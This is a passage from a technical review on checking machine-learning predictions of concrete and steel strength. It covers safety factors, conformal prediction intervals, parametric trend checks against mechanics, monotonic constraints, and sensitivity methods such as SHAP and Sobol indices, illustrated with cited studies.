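2. Simulate how much the predictions vary when the materials and dimensions vary, and combine this with the scatter.
3. Work out the design strength and the safety factor it requires.
4. If that factor exceeds the code's 1.25, reduce the model's predictions until 1.25 is enough.

For studs in lightweight concrete, the neural network and the support vector machine had the best test scores, with r² values of 0.961 and 0.955. However, they needed reductions of 9% and 10%, while CatBoost, with an r² of 0.931, needed none. Degtyarev and Hicks suggest that the first two models generalize poorly and that a reliability analysis can reveal this. The evidence is weak, because the reliability analysis used all 90 specimens and only 18 were in the test set. CatBoost's RMSE was 3.3 kN on the training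 set and 4.9 kN on the test set, while the neural network's was 5.3 and 4.2 kN, so including the training specimens favoured CatBoost. Still, the example shows that the model with the highest r² need not give the highest design strength.

Estimates of m and V from a small test set are uncertain, so Lux and colleagues used the unfavourable ends of 95% confidence intervals. This lowered XGBoost's mean from 1.017 to 0.998 and raised its CoV from about 10% to 12%. They then subtracted an assumed 5% scatter in the experiments, which reduced the CoV to 10.9%.

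The shape of the distribution is a bigger concern. For the 784 beams, the first formula gives a φ of 0.65 for XGBoost and 0.64 for Tran's model. All 196 test beams were stronger than Tran's reduced prediction, but the beam with a ratio of 0.38 would have failed at less than 60% of XGBoost's reduced prediction. Under a lognormal distribution with XGBoost's mean and CoV, a ratio that low has a probability of less than one in a billion, so the formula does not describe XGBoost's worst errors. With a target probability of 0.0012, we would expect only 0.2 failures in 196 beams, so a test set of this size can show that a safety factor is inadequate but can't confirm that it is adequate.

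### Prediction intervals and their coverage

Using a single safety factor assumes that a model is equally reliable for every specimen. A prediction interval instead gives a range for each specimen's strength, such as 240 to 330 kN, that should contain the measured value in a stated share of cases. Researchers check the intervals by calculating their coverage, which is the share of test measurements that fall inside them.

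Boruah (2026), in *Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength*, checked intervals for the stress that 437 steels can withstand under repeated loading. A gradient-boosting model had an R² of 0.976. The simplest intervals came from a method called split conformal prediction:

1. Set aside some specimens, here about 87, for calibration only.
2. Train the model on the others and predict the calibration specimens.
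3. Find the error that about 90% of them do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size.
4. Add and subtract that error from every new prediction.

Boruah repeated this with 50 random splits and grouped the test steels by predicted strength. The table compares the method with two alternatives. One scales each interval by a second model's estimate of the likely error, and the other calibrates each quarter of the range separately.

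| Predicted strength | Coverage, constant width | Coverage, scaled width | Coverage, separate quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.9% | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| Second quarter | 97.4% | 94.0% | 93.9% |
| Third quarter | 96.6% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| Highest quarter | 75.8% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| All steels | 91.8% | 90.6% | 93.0% |

The constant-width intervals meet their 90% target overall, but they miss almost a quarter of the strongest steels. A check for bias would not have revealed this, because the average error for the strongest steels was almost exactly zero. Their errors were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 41 MPa, compared with 16 MPa for the other steels.

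Scaling the intervals fixed most of the problem without widening them on average. Calibrating each quarter separately fixed all of it, but made the intervals 12% wider than the scaled ones. Part of the extra width comes from the sample-size correction, which is larger for small calibration groups of about 22 steels.

Estimating coverage for a group takes a fair amount of data. With 22 test specimens in a group, chance alone typically moves the coverage by about six percentage points, so averaging over many splits helps. Random splits also don't measure coverage for steels from new sources, where it can be far lower. It fell to 37.6% in the earlier example.

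Researchers should count strength measurements above and below a prediction interval separately, because only those below it are unsafe. If a 90% interval has equal misses on each side, 5% of specimens fall below it. Its lower end then matches the Eurocodes' "characteristic" strength, which is well above the design strength.

The spread of predictions within an ensemble measures how much the models disagree. It is not a prediction interval, because it leaves out the scatter between specimens that no model can predict. Boruah trained 100 models on random resamples of the data, and the middle 90% of their predictions contained only 65% of the measured values.

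Checking the stated uncertainty can also change which model researchers choose. Zviazhynski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting concrete strength using machine learning and fresh-state measurements*, divided each error by the model's stated uncertainty and compared the results with a normal distribution. They scored the mismatch from 0 (best) to 1. When they added slump, a measure of how far fresh concrete settles, to the inputs for 56-day strength, R² fell from 0.834 to 0.821 but the mismatch improved from 0.200 to 0.133. Researchers using R² alone would have left slump out. Only 20 mixes had a 56-day strength, so either change could be due to chance.

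Their experiments on new concrete give a more direct reason to consider slump. For one new mix with a measured 28-day strength of 28 MPa, the model without slump overestimated the strength, and its 90% interval did not include the measured value. With slump, the prediction was closer and the interval included the measured value.

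## Checking predicted trends against mechanics by parametric analysis

A model can predict measured strengths well and still predict that a beam gets weaker when its concrete gets stronger. Researchers can find such faults with a parametric analysis, in which they vary one input, hold the others fixed, and compare the change in the prediction with the change expected from mechanics. This requires no new experiments, so they can check predictions even for beams larger than any laboratory has tested.

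### Writing down the expected trends

Researchers should write down the expected trends before they look at any curves, because it is easy to find an explanation for a strange curve afterwards. For slender beams without stirrups, the list might look like this:

| Input that increases | Expected change in shear stress at failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Falls | Size effect in experiments |
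| Concrete strength | Rises, but less than proportionally | Cube root in the 2004 Eurocode 2, square root in the old ACI equation |
| Proportion of steel | Rises, but less than proportionally | Cube root in the 2004 Eurocode 2 |
| Slenderness | Falls, then levels off | Short beams carry part of the load straight to the supports, like an arch |
| Width | Hardly changes | Force grows roughly in proportion to width |

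The list of expected trends should include rates of change where mechanics or a trusted equation supplies them. A 10% increase in concrete strength raises the shear stress by about 3% if the stress varies with the cube root of concrete strength, or about 5% if it varies with the square root. A model that predicts a 15% rise has the right direction but probably the wrong rate.

### Running the check

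1. Choose several real specimens from the database as base points, including some close to the intended use.
2. Vary one input in small steps across its range in the training data, and beyond that range if engineers might use the model there.
3. Adjust any other inputs that could not stay fixed in a real specimen.
4. Plot the prediction against the input, with a histogram of the training values beneath it and the design code's curve for comparison.
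5. Repeat from the other base points.
6. Retrain the model on different samples of the data and see whether any wrong trend remains.

The histogram shows which parts of the curve are supported by data. A dip in a range with several hundred specimens is more serious than one in a range with only three, although both matter to an engineer designing a beam in that range. Tree models produce curves with small steps, so a dip much smaller than the model's usual error may be harmless.

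A parametric analysis needs more than one base point, the set of values at which the other inputs are held fixed, because a trend can be right for lightly reinforced beams and wrong for heavily reinforced ones. In *A general framework of high-performance machine learning algorithms*, Markou, Bakas and colleagues (2024) plot three curves per input, with the other inputs held at their 25th percentiles, medians and 75th percentiles in turn. They apply this to models trained on 35,849 simulated beams without stirrups.

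Setting inputs at percentiles is convenient, but it can produce beams that don't exist in the data. The simulated beams have spans of 5 to 11.6 times their total depth. If we hold the span at its median of 5.7 m and vary the total depth over its full range, from 300 to 1,350 mm, the ratio of span to depth falls from 19 to 4.2. Both ends of the curve then represent beams unlike any the model was trained on. Increasing the span in proportion to the depth avoids this.

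With many inputs and base points, it helps to count how often the predicted trend contradicts mechanics. A medical study, *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (2026), did a similar count by varying, one at a time, seven inputs whose effects doctors agree on. The predicted risk moved the wrong way in 47.5% of the changes for an unconstrained XGBoost model and in 41.1% for logistic regression, so simple models need the check too.

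### Partial dependence and individual curves

Instead of a few base points, researchers can use every specimen in the database. Let f be the model, x the input to vary, and zᵢ all the other inputs of specimen i. The individual curve for that specimen is

fᵢ(x) = f(x, zᵢ)

The partial dependence is the average of these curves over all N specimens:

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, zᵢ)

To find the partial dependence on depth, for example, we set the depth of every beam in the database to 200 mm, leave its other properties unchanged, and average the predictions. Then we do the same for 220 mm, 240 mm and so on.

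Partial dependence, the average of the individual curves, has the right shape in two simple cases. If the input adds the same amount to every specimen's strength, the partial dependence is that effect plus a constant. If the input multiplies every specimen's strength by the same factor, the partial dependence is that factor times a constant. Distinguishing the two cases requires the individual curves, which are parallel in the first case and spread apart in the second.

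In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, a language model sets the weights of a small neural network directly after reading 300 records from the standard concrete dataset. The network adds the effect of age to the effect of the mix, so every mix gains the same number of megapascals between 3 and 28 days. In real concrete, a strong mix gains more than a weak one. As a result, the network overpredicts the three-day strength of rich, dry mixes by 7 to 15 MPa, an unsafe error. A partial dependence plot for age could still look reasonable because it averages the predictions over all mixes.

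Averaging can also hide opposite trends. Fly ash reacts slowly, so replacing some of the cement with it usually lowers the strength at 3 days but may raise it at 90 days. If the database contains both ages, the partial dependence curve could be nearly flat even though fly ash affects strength at each age. Plotting the individual curves as thin lines behind the average shows the opposite trends.

### The size effect in beams without stirrups

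The 2004 version of Eurocode 2 makes the shear stress at failure proportional to

[1 + √(200/d)] × (ρ f)^(1/3)

where d is the depth in millimetres, ρ the proportion of steel and f the concrete strength. The code limits the first factor to 2. With ρ and f fixed, the stress changes with depth only through 1 + √(200/d).

This example is constructed, not a published result. Suppose this formula is exactly right and a tree-based model has learned it perfectly from beams up to 500 mm deep. For deeper beams, the model's prediction stays at its 500 mm value. The table gives the errors of one such model that predicts stress and of another that predicts force for beams of constant width.

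| Depth (mm) | 1 + √(200/d) | Error when predicting stress | Error when predicting force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 1.50 | 9% too high | 32% too low |
| 2,000 | 1.32 | 24% too high | 69% too low |
| 6,000 | 1.18 | 38% too high | 88% too low |

The stress model is unsafe for deep beams because it misses the continued fall in stress beyond a depth of 500 mm. The force model is safe but too conservative to be useful, since it predicts that a beam 2 m deep carries no more than one 500 mm deep. A random test set of beams up to 500 mm deep would not reveal either fault. On a parametric plot, each fault appears as a horizontal line starting at 500 mm.

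The size of the unsafe error depends on the formula we assume. David and colleagues include the Compression Chord Capacity Model, which is based on the strength of the uncracked concrete at the top of the beam. For beams of fixed slenderness and steel proportion, the stress it predicts is proportional to 1/√(1 + d/200), apart from a lower limit. If that formula were right, the stress model's predictions would be 20% too high at d = 800 mm and 77% too high at d = 2,000 mm.

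Experts still argue about the form of the size effect. *Critique of Critical Shear Crack Theory (CSCT) for fib Model Code Articles* (2018), for example, criticizes one of the leading theories. Researchers can therefore be confident that the curve should fall with depth, but not about how steeply. A good check is to plot the model's curve with two or three accepted formulas and see whether it lies outside all of them.

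The choice of which variables to hold fixed also matters. In Eurocode 2, the stress varies with the cube root of the proportion of steel, so the tenfold fall in that proportion from the smallest to the largest of the 784 beams would alone lower the stress by a factor of about 2.2. If a model wrongly attributes this drop to depth, its curve will fall with depth as expected, but much too steeply.

### Checks on published models

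Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Informed Genetic Superposition Programming*, checked trends in equations for the shear strength of 213 concrete beams with steel fibres. They compared ordinary genetic programming with a version that develops separate terms for concrete, steel and fibres before combining them. In each of 30 trials per method, they raised one input by 1% from its median and calculated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in predicted strength divided by the percentage change in the input.

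| Input | Expected sign | Elasticity, separate terms | Elasticity, ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | + | 0.33 ± 0.07 | 0.23 ± 0.14 |
| Proportion of steel | + | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.13 |
| Amount of fibre | + | 0.12 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.08 |
| Slenderness | − | −0.28 ± 0.07 | −0.19 ± 0.15 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over the 30 trials. All the means have the expected sign, but the ordinary method's results vary so much that, if they are roughly normally distributed, about one equation in eight has the wrong sign for steel or for fibre. This matters because an engineer would use only one equation. The method with separate terms was more consistent and more accurate, with a median test RMSE 23% lower.

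The elasticity of 0.33 for concrete strength matches the cube root in Eurocode 2, which is reassuring even though that formula is for concrete without fibres. The table is good evidence that the equations give sensible trends near the median beam, but Khorshidi and colleagues calculated the elasticities only at that point. Depth is not among the four inputs, so the table provides no evidence about the size effect.

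To estimate how close a cracked beam is to failure, Shamszadeh, Kumar and Ferche (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Structural Health Assessment*, used a type of model whose trends engineers can read directly. For two beams with the same maximum diagonal crack width, the model predicts that the deeper one is farther from failure. This is plausible because cracks tend to be wider in deeper beams, so the same width is less serious in a deeper beam.

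Some papers also use the term "parametric study" for a sensitivity analysis. For example, Sulaiman, Ibrahim and Imran (2024), in *Study the Efficiency of the XGBoost Algorithm for Squat RC Wall*, removed one input at a time and recorded how much the error rose. This ranks the inputs but doesn't show whether strength rises or falls as each input increases.

Plotting the trends would have given reason to question that model, which has a reported R² of 0.992 for the shear strength of low walls. After the researchers removed outliers and other unsuitable records, eight of the 25 inputs had only one value. Every wall in the remaining data has a total vertical reinforcement ratio of 0.30% and the same bar spacing. The model's predictions therefore cannot change with either input, even if an engineer doubles the vertical reinforcement ratio.

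### A concrete model that broke the expected trend

Sideways pressure on concrete closes its cracks, so concrete should get stronger as this confining pressure rises. *Physics-Informed Gaussian Process Regression for the Constitutive Modeling of Concrete* (Li, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learned model follows this trend. The study took an established material model for finite-element simulations and replaced the part that determines the concrete's strength with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a smooth function to data and estimates its own uncertainty.

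The machine-learning model was trained on experiments at confining pressures of 7, 14, 20 and 34 MPa, and its predictions were compared with those of the established model at pressures between and beyond these values. Without constraints, R² was about 0.95 at pressures from 15 to 18 MPa. But above 34 MPa, the predicted strength fell as the pressure rose, and at 39 MPa R² was −3.70.

When the researchers added eight sets of simulated results, the mean R² rose from 0.49 to 0.98. Away from the training data, however, they could not be 95% confident that strength rises with pressure, a problem that can't be detected from the mean R² alone.

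They then trained the model on the original four experiments with two constraints:

- Strength must not fall as confining pressure rises.
- As the concrete is sheared further, the stress it can resist must not fall before its peak or rise after it.

This raised the mean R² from 0.49 to 0.88, and R² at 39 MPa from −3.70 to 0.75. Both constraints were necessary. With only the first, the model correctly predicted that the concrete would soften after its peak, but wrongly predicted that it would then harden again with further deformation. Correcting the trend with pressure had not corrected the trend with deformation, so each important input needs its own check.

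The improvement may look larger than it would against tests on real concrete, because the reference values came from the established model, whose equations make strength rise with pressure. The constraint therefore moved the new model towards the established one, which suggests better accuracy only to the extent that the established model is accurate.

### Building mechanics into a model

If a parametric analysis reveals a wrong trend, researchers can correct the data, add missing inputs or build the expected trend into the model.

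A monotonic constraint prevents the prediction from falling, or from rising, as one input increases. In a boosted tree model, the algorithm rejects any split on that input that would put the predictions on its two sides in the wrong order, and limits later splits so that they cannot reverse that order. Each tree then follows the trend, and so does their sum. *DISSOLVR* (2026), a study of chemical solubility, proves this for trees added with nonnegative weights. It also proves that the constraint never makes a model better at fitting random noise, which is why constraints can reduce overfitting.

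Researchers have applied monotonic constraints to slope stability in *Machine learning with monotonic constraint for geotechnical engineering applications* (2024) and to beams strengthened with fibre-reinforced polymer in *Predicting the shear strength of rectangular RC beams* (2024).

A monotonic constraint does not solve the problem with deep beams. The stress model in the illustration predicts a constant value beyond 500 mm, which satisfies the constraint because it never rises with depth, but the prediction is 24% too high at 2,000 mm.

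Mechanics-based inputs and outputs can improve predictions further. Instead of predicting stress, the tree model could predict the ratio of the measured strength to the Eurocode 2 formula's result, and an engineer would multiply the formula's result by this ratio. Beyond 500 mm, the model would hold the ratio constant, so the predicted strength would continue to follow the formula. In the illustration, this removes the error at 2,000 mm.

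Another option is to build the model around a known term, such as a logarithm for the effect of age. Khorshidi and colleagues did this only partly, choosing which inputs belonged together but letting the algorithm find the form of each term. A known term helps less if a flexible model can undo it. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, tried a hybrid that adds a logarithmic effect of age to the concrete strength predicted by a neural network, which also had age as an input. For concretes older than those in the training data, the combined prediction did not follow a logarithm at all, and the hybrid was about as inaccurate as an ordinary network.

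### Constraining the age-strength curve

The main method of Claes and colleagues constrains the partial dependence itself. They used the 1,030 concrete records and assumed that strength follows

a × ln(age) + b

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the usual squared error on the measured strengths and the squared gap between the network's partial dependence on age and this curve. The algorithm first fits the constants a and b to the raw strengths, then updates them as the network improves.

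They trained the networks on only 100, 50 or 25 records, used an equal number to choose the settings, and repeated each case with 20 random splits. In the interpolation tests, the records covered all ages. The constraint reduced the test error most with the smallest training sets. With 100 records it added little, because the ordinary network was about as accurate as the constrained one and its curve was already logarithmic.

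For extrapolation, they removed all concretes older than 15 days from training and tested on the 706 records above that age. Here it mattered where they applied the constraint:

- When they applied it only at the ages in the training data, it reduced the error somewhat if there were enough training records. With fewer records, the network was no better than an ordinary one, or even worse.
- When they applied it at evenly spaced ages over the whole range, the error was far lower and came close to the error for interpolation.

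The first version did much worse because it did not restrict the curve beyond 15 days. Researchers would likewise need to impose a constraint on beam depth at depths where they have no beams.

The constraint also applies only to the average curve. The predicted trends for individual mixes can still be wrong if their errors cancel in the average, so researchers should plot the individual curves of a constrained model too.

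### The cost of assuming the wrong trend

Claes and colleagues repeated the concrete experiment with a deliberately wrong assumption, that strength grows with the square root of age. In interpolation, the constrained networks lost their advantage over ordinary ones. In extrapolation, they were still much more accurate than ordinary networks, and almost as accurate as with the logarithm.

That second result is encouraging, but it probably depends on the ages in the data. Suppose a concrete reaches 20 MPa at 3 days and 35 MPa at 14 days. A logarithmic curve through those two points gives 42 MPa at 28 days and 67 MPa at one year. A square-root curve gives 47 and 150 MPa. The curves are fairly close at 28 days, and 425 of the 706 test records are 28-day strengths. Relying on the square root for old concrete could be badly unsafe.

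In the beam illustration, if the true size effect follows the Compression Chord Capacity Model, a tree model that corrects the Eurocode 2 formula will predict about 43% too high at 2,000 mm. That error is large, but smaller than the 77% error of the model with no assumed trend. A wrong formula whose trend has the right direction can be better than none, but the engineer may trust the resulting model more because it is based on an accepted code.

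Imposing a trend in the wrong direction is worse. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of models that predict loan defaults, deliberately reversed its constraints and found large, consistent losses of accuracy. This suggests that if imposing an expected trend on a structural model greatly increases its error on held-out specimens, researchers should question the trend, the data and the other inputs before keeping the constraint.

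Even a correct constraint can reduce accuracy for some inputs. At a confining pressure of 6 MPa, just below the training range, the constrained model of Li, Sharma and colleagues had an R² of 0.60, compared with 0.78 for the unconstrained one. Researchers should therefore compare constrained and unconstrained models over the whole range of intended use.

### Limits of parametric analysis

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can describe a specimen that nobody could make. The inputs for concrete are quantities per cubic metre, so their volumes must add up to one cubic metre. Raising the cement from 200 to 500 kg adds about 95 litres of solid material, and the mix no longer fits if the other quantities stay the same. To keep the volume constant, we would have to remove about 250 kg of aggregate, and the predicted trend would then reflect both changes.

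Partial dependence combines every value of one input with every specimen, so it can include specimens that could not exist. In a beam database, it would pair the depth of the largest beam with the width and span of the smallest. Claes and colleagues note that this makes the plots less faithful when inputs are strongly correlated. A strange trend may therefore come from impossible specimens, even if the model behaves well for real ones. Restricting each individual curve to values found among similar specimens reduces the problem but shortens the curves.

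Some true trends are not monotonic. Less water normally makes concrete stronger, but a mix with too little water is hard to compact. In the records used for the hand-built network, the two driest mixes were 8 and 15 MPa weaker than a straight-line trend predicts. Two mixes are weak evidence of where the benefit ends, but a strict monotonic constraint would prevent a model from ever predicting a reversal. Li, Sharma and colleagues point out that concrete can harden again under very high pressure or extreme impact, as its pores collapse. Their second constraint would be wrong under those conditions, so they limit it to moderate pressures.

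Passing a trend check is also not evidence for a model that was constrained to pass it. The constrained model in the cancer study had no violations because its constraints made them impossible. The evidence for such a model has to come from its errors on new specimens.

A smooth and plausible curve can still give inaccurate values. If a model overestimates every beam's strength by 20%, its curves have the right shape but every prediction is unsafe. Parametric analysis can reveal a wrong trend, which is a good reason to reject or repair a model, but finding the right trend does not show that the predicted values are accurate.

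## Choosing inputs and running a sensitivity analysis

A parametric analysis shows how a prediction changes with one input. A sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the predictions or their accuracy, and usually ranks the inputs. Researchers use the ranking to decide which inputs to keep, and often also as evidence that the model has learned the right mechanics. The ranking is much weaker support for that conclusion than for the choice of inputs, because it describes the model, which may be accurate for the wrong reasons.

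### Choosing inputs before training

Researchers should choose candidate inputs from mechanics and existing design equations before looking at correlations. For each quantity that ought to matter, they can note whether the database records it and, if not, which recorded inputs tend to vary with it. Each input must also be something an engineer will know when using the model. For example, the width of the final crack would improve predictions of shear strength, but an engineer can't measure it when designing a new beam.

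Including every recorded input makes overfitting more likely. M. Z. Naser's *A Look into How Machine Learning is Reshaping Engineering Models* cites two rules of thumb, one requiring at least 10 records per input and the other at least 23. One of the paper's data sets has 140 fire experiments on concrete columns and eight inputs, or 17.5 records per input. It meets only the looser rule, although the paper reports that all its criteria are satisfied. Both rules are probably too lenient for structural data, where several records often come from one study.

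### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a trained model loses when we scramble one input:

1. Calculate the model's error on held-out specimens.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among those specimens, leaving the other inputs and the measured strengths in place.
3. Predict again with the same model and calculate the new error.
4. Repeat with other random shuffles and average the results.
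5. Do the same for every other input.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the importance as a ratio:

importance = error after shuffling / error before shuffling

A ratio of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the input, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the error. Other researchers use the difference between the errors before and after scrambling.

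As a constructed example, suppose a model predicts shear strength from depth and reinforcement alone, and each has only two values.

| | Light reinforcement | Heavy reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow beam | 100 kN | 140 kN |
| Deep beam | 200 kN | 320 kN |

If the four kinds of beam are equally common and the model's RMSE is 20 kN, shuffling the reinforcement values raises the RMSE to about 66 kN, and shuffling the depth values raises it to about 105 kN. The model therefore relies more on depth than on reinforcement.

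In a real database, shuffling would create many deep beams with heavy reinforcement, so the measured importance would depend partly on predictions for beams that hardly occur in the data.

### SHAP values

SHAP values divide a single prediction among the inputs. They start from a base value, usually the model's average prediction, and together they add up to the difference between that average and the prediction for the specimen. In the example, the average is 190 kN and the prediction for a deep beam with heavy reinforcement is 320 kN, so there are 130 kN to divide:

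1. Suppose we first learn that the beam is deep. The average prediction for deep beams is 260 kN, so depth contributes 70 kN. Learning that the reinforcement is heavy then adds the remaining 60 kN.
2. Now reverse the order. The average for heavily reinforced beams is 230 kN, so reinforcement contributes 40 kN and depth the remaining 90 kN.
3. Average the two orders. Depth gets 80 kN and reinforcement gets 50 kN.

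With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. *Machine learning enabled design of sustainable alloys considering real world constraints* (2026) gives the general formula for the SHAP value of input i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, n is the total number of inputs, and f(S) is the expected prediction when we know only the inputs in S. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With eight inputs, there are 40,320 possible orders, but the sum for each input has only 128 terms.

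Researchers rank the inputs by averaging each input's absolute SHAP values over all specimens. In the example, this gives 70 kN for depth and 40 kN for reinforcement.

The calculation of SHAP values doesn't use the measured strengths. If the deep beam with heavy reinforcement had failed at 250 kN, its SHAP values would still add up to 130 kN. Plausible SHAP values are therefore not evidence that the prediction is accurate.

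Papers should also state how they calculated f(S). Averaging over the whole database, as here, can include beams that could not exist. Averaging only over similar specimens avoids that, but it can credit an input the model never uses because that input varies with one it does use.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the predictions among the inputs. The first-order index measures the effect of an input on its own:

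1. Calculate the average prediction at each value of the input.
2. Calculate the variance of those averages.
3. Divide it by the variance of all the predictions.

In the example, the predictions have a variance of 6,900 kN². The average prediction is 120 kN for shallow beams and 260 kN for deep ones. These two averages have a variance of 4,900 kN², so the first-order index of depth is 4,900/6,900, or 0.71. The index of reinforcement is 0.23. The remaining 0.06 comes from the interaction between depth and reinforcement, because heavy reinforcement adds 40 kN to the prediction for a shallow beam but 120 kN for a deep one.

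An input's total index, which includes its interactions with other inputs, is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if we fixed every other input. It is 0.77 for depth and 0.29 for reinforcement. These add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction between depth and reinforcement.

According to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026), a standard calculation of sensitivity indices needs N(p + 2) predictions, where N is the sample size and p is the number of inputs. With 14 inputs and an N of 1,000, that is 16,000 predictions. A trained model can produce them in seconds, but a finite-element program that takes an hour per run would need almost two years. *Physics-Informed Sensitivity Analysis for Enhanced Structural Health Assessment* (2026), a study of a steel-concrete bridge, describes a faster method that fits a polynomial to the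 simulations and calculates the indices from it. Any error in the polynomial carries over to the indices.

The usual division of output variance among inputs assumes that the inputs are independent, as *Numerical Investigation of Preferential Flow Paths in Enzymatically Induced Calcite Precipitation* (2025) notes. Inputs in structural databases are rarely independent. The sensitivity indices also depend on the range chosen for each input. Depth will look much more important if it varies from 200 to 2,000 mm than from 200 to 400 mm.

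### Importance to the model and cause in the structure

*Interpretable XGBoost-SHAP Machine-Learning Model for Shear Strength Prediction of Squat RC Walls* shows how researchers commonly use these methods. It trained XGBoost on 70% of 434 squat walls, reported an accuracy of about 97% on the rest, and presented the SHAP values as a physical interpretation of how strength depends on the inputs. SHAP values show which inputs the model used, but an input can help predict strength without affecting it if it is correlated with something that does.

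*Inference Limits of Routine Cement Characterization for CEM I Performance* (Ghorayeb, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 476 cements from 23 European producers. Across all cement types, density and calcium oxide content correlated most closely with 28-day strength, partly because they show whether a cement is pure Portland or a blend. Among the 311 pure Portland cements, fineness correlated most closely. The ranking changed with the choice of samples, even though the underlying chemistry of cement was the same.

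Magnesium oxide correlated with strength at about −0.30 among the Portland cements. Ghorayeb and colleagues don't interpret this as an effect of magnesium oxide on strength, because the correlation may reflect the raw materials and kilns of particular producers. A plant that reduced its magnesium oxide to raise strength might therefore gain none. In the data on alkali-activated concrete, specimen shape may similarly have been a proxy for the study each result came from.

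Evidence of cause has to come from elsewhere, such as mechanics or experiments that change one property at a time. For example, a laboratory could cast pairs of deep beams that differ only in their reinforcement.

### What happens when an important input is missing

Omitted-variable bias is the distortion that arises when a physically important input is missing and others stand in for it. In a linear model, we can calculate it:

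fitted effect = true effect + (effect of missing input × its change per unit of the included input)

Suppose that shear stress at failure falls by 0.5 MPa for each extra metre of depth and rises by 0.4 MPa for each extra percentage point of steel. Suppose also that beams in the database have one percentage point less steel for each extra metre of depth. A model without steel as an input will then predict that stress falls by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 MPa for each extra metre of depth.

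The model does not include the amount of steel as an input. Its predictions are fine for beams with the usual combination of depth and steel, but they are too low for a deep beam with plenty of steel and, more dangerously, too high for a shallow beam with very little. An importance ranking can't reveal this problem because it ranks only the inputs the model uses.

Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues demonstrated the problem by predicting the drift capacity of 164 reinforced concrete walls, apparently the same ones that Abdullah and Wallace used for their drift equation. The database had 11 inputs. The researchers treated slenderness and shear demand (the peak shear stress divided by the square root of concrete strength) as physically important because both appear in that equation.

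The study used 70% of the walls for training and 30% for testing, and tuned each random forest by three-fold cross-validation. The table gives the results, and its last two rows are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Inputs to the forest | Test R² | Test RMSE (percentage points of drift) |
|---|---|---|
| Slenderness and shear demand | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Every input except shear demand | 0.52 | 0.40 |
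| The five most important inputs from the forest above | 0.56 | 0.40 |

Replacing shear demand with the nine other available inputs lowered R² by 23.5%. The resulting forest also fitted the training set much better than the test set, a sign of overfitting. Keeping only the most important inputs narrowed the gap between training and test scores, but left the RMSE unchanged and raised R² only slightly.

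Support vector machines gave a similar result. Using every input except slenderness lowered the test R² by 57.1% and raised the RMSE by 10.2%. Then removing inputs based on their importance made the model worse.

The example supports the argument, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test set has only about 49 walls. With a set that small, the standard error is roughly 0.08 for an R² of 0.68 and 0.10 for an R² of 0.52, so a good part of the difference could be chance.

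The figures are also not quite consistent with a single test set. An R² of 0.68 and an RMSE of 0.36 imply that the measured drifts have a standard deviation of about 0.64. On the same walls, an RMSE of 0.40 would give an R² of about 0.60, not 0.52. The forests may have had different random test sets, or the paper's R² may be the squared correlation coefficient, r².

The forests also differ in two ways, since the second lacks shear demand and has nine extra inputs. With about 115 training walls, the extra inputs alone could have caused overfitting. Training one forest on all 11 inputs and another on slenderness alone would help separate the two explanations.

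The two-input forest probably also had an advantage, because its inputs came from an equation that Abdullah and Wallace had apparently fitted to all the walls, including the test walls.

Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues conclude that slenderness and shear demand are most likely the only inputs that can truly explain wall drift. Their results don't establish that, and the drift equation also includes a term for the layout of the steel hoops.

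### Different models with similar accuracy

The second part of the wall example concerns underspecification, in which several different models fit the data equally well. Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues trained two more forests, each with slenderness and three other inputs:

- One used the spacing of the hoops, the distance between supported bars and the length of the reinforced wall edge, each relative to another dimension.
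- The other used the ratio of the steel's tensile strength to its yield strength, the ratio of provided to required hoops at the wall edge, and the axial load.

Both forests had an R² of 0.85 on the training set. On the test set, they had R² values of 0.51 and 0.52, and both had an RMSE of 0.43. SHAP ranked slenderness first in each. After slenderness, one forest relied about equally on its three measures of layout, and the other on the steel ratio and the hoop ratio. Because the two forests are similarly accurate, their accuracy gives no reason to prefer either account of which inputs matter.

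Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because an input can't be important in a forest that doesn't include it. The two forests are equally accurate, but both also lack shear demand and score well below the 0.68 of the simpler forest that includes it. A researcher who compared all three would choose the simpler one.

A disagreement between a forest and a support vector machine is more informative because it concerns the direction of an effect. As the ratio of provided to required hoops rose, the forest predicted a lower drift capacity and the support vector machine a higher one. The support vector machine's trend is more plausible because hoops confine the concrete and delay crushing. Plotting the predicted trends would be more useful here than comparing accuracy.

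The statistician Leo Breiman called this existence of many good models the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, notes that such models can be indistinguishable even on a randomly held-out test set. Choosing between them requires either knowledge of the subject or harder tests, such as predicting the results of whole studies left out of training.

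Fisher and colleagues propose measuring an input's importance across all models of a given type whose error is close to that of a good reference model. Researchers can drop an input with little loss of accuracy if even its highest importance is low. If even the lowest is high, every good model of that type relies on the input. A wide range means that the data don't determine how much the input matters.

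### Nine algorithms and 193 beams

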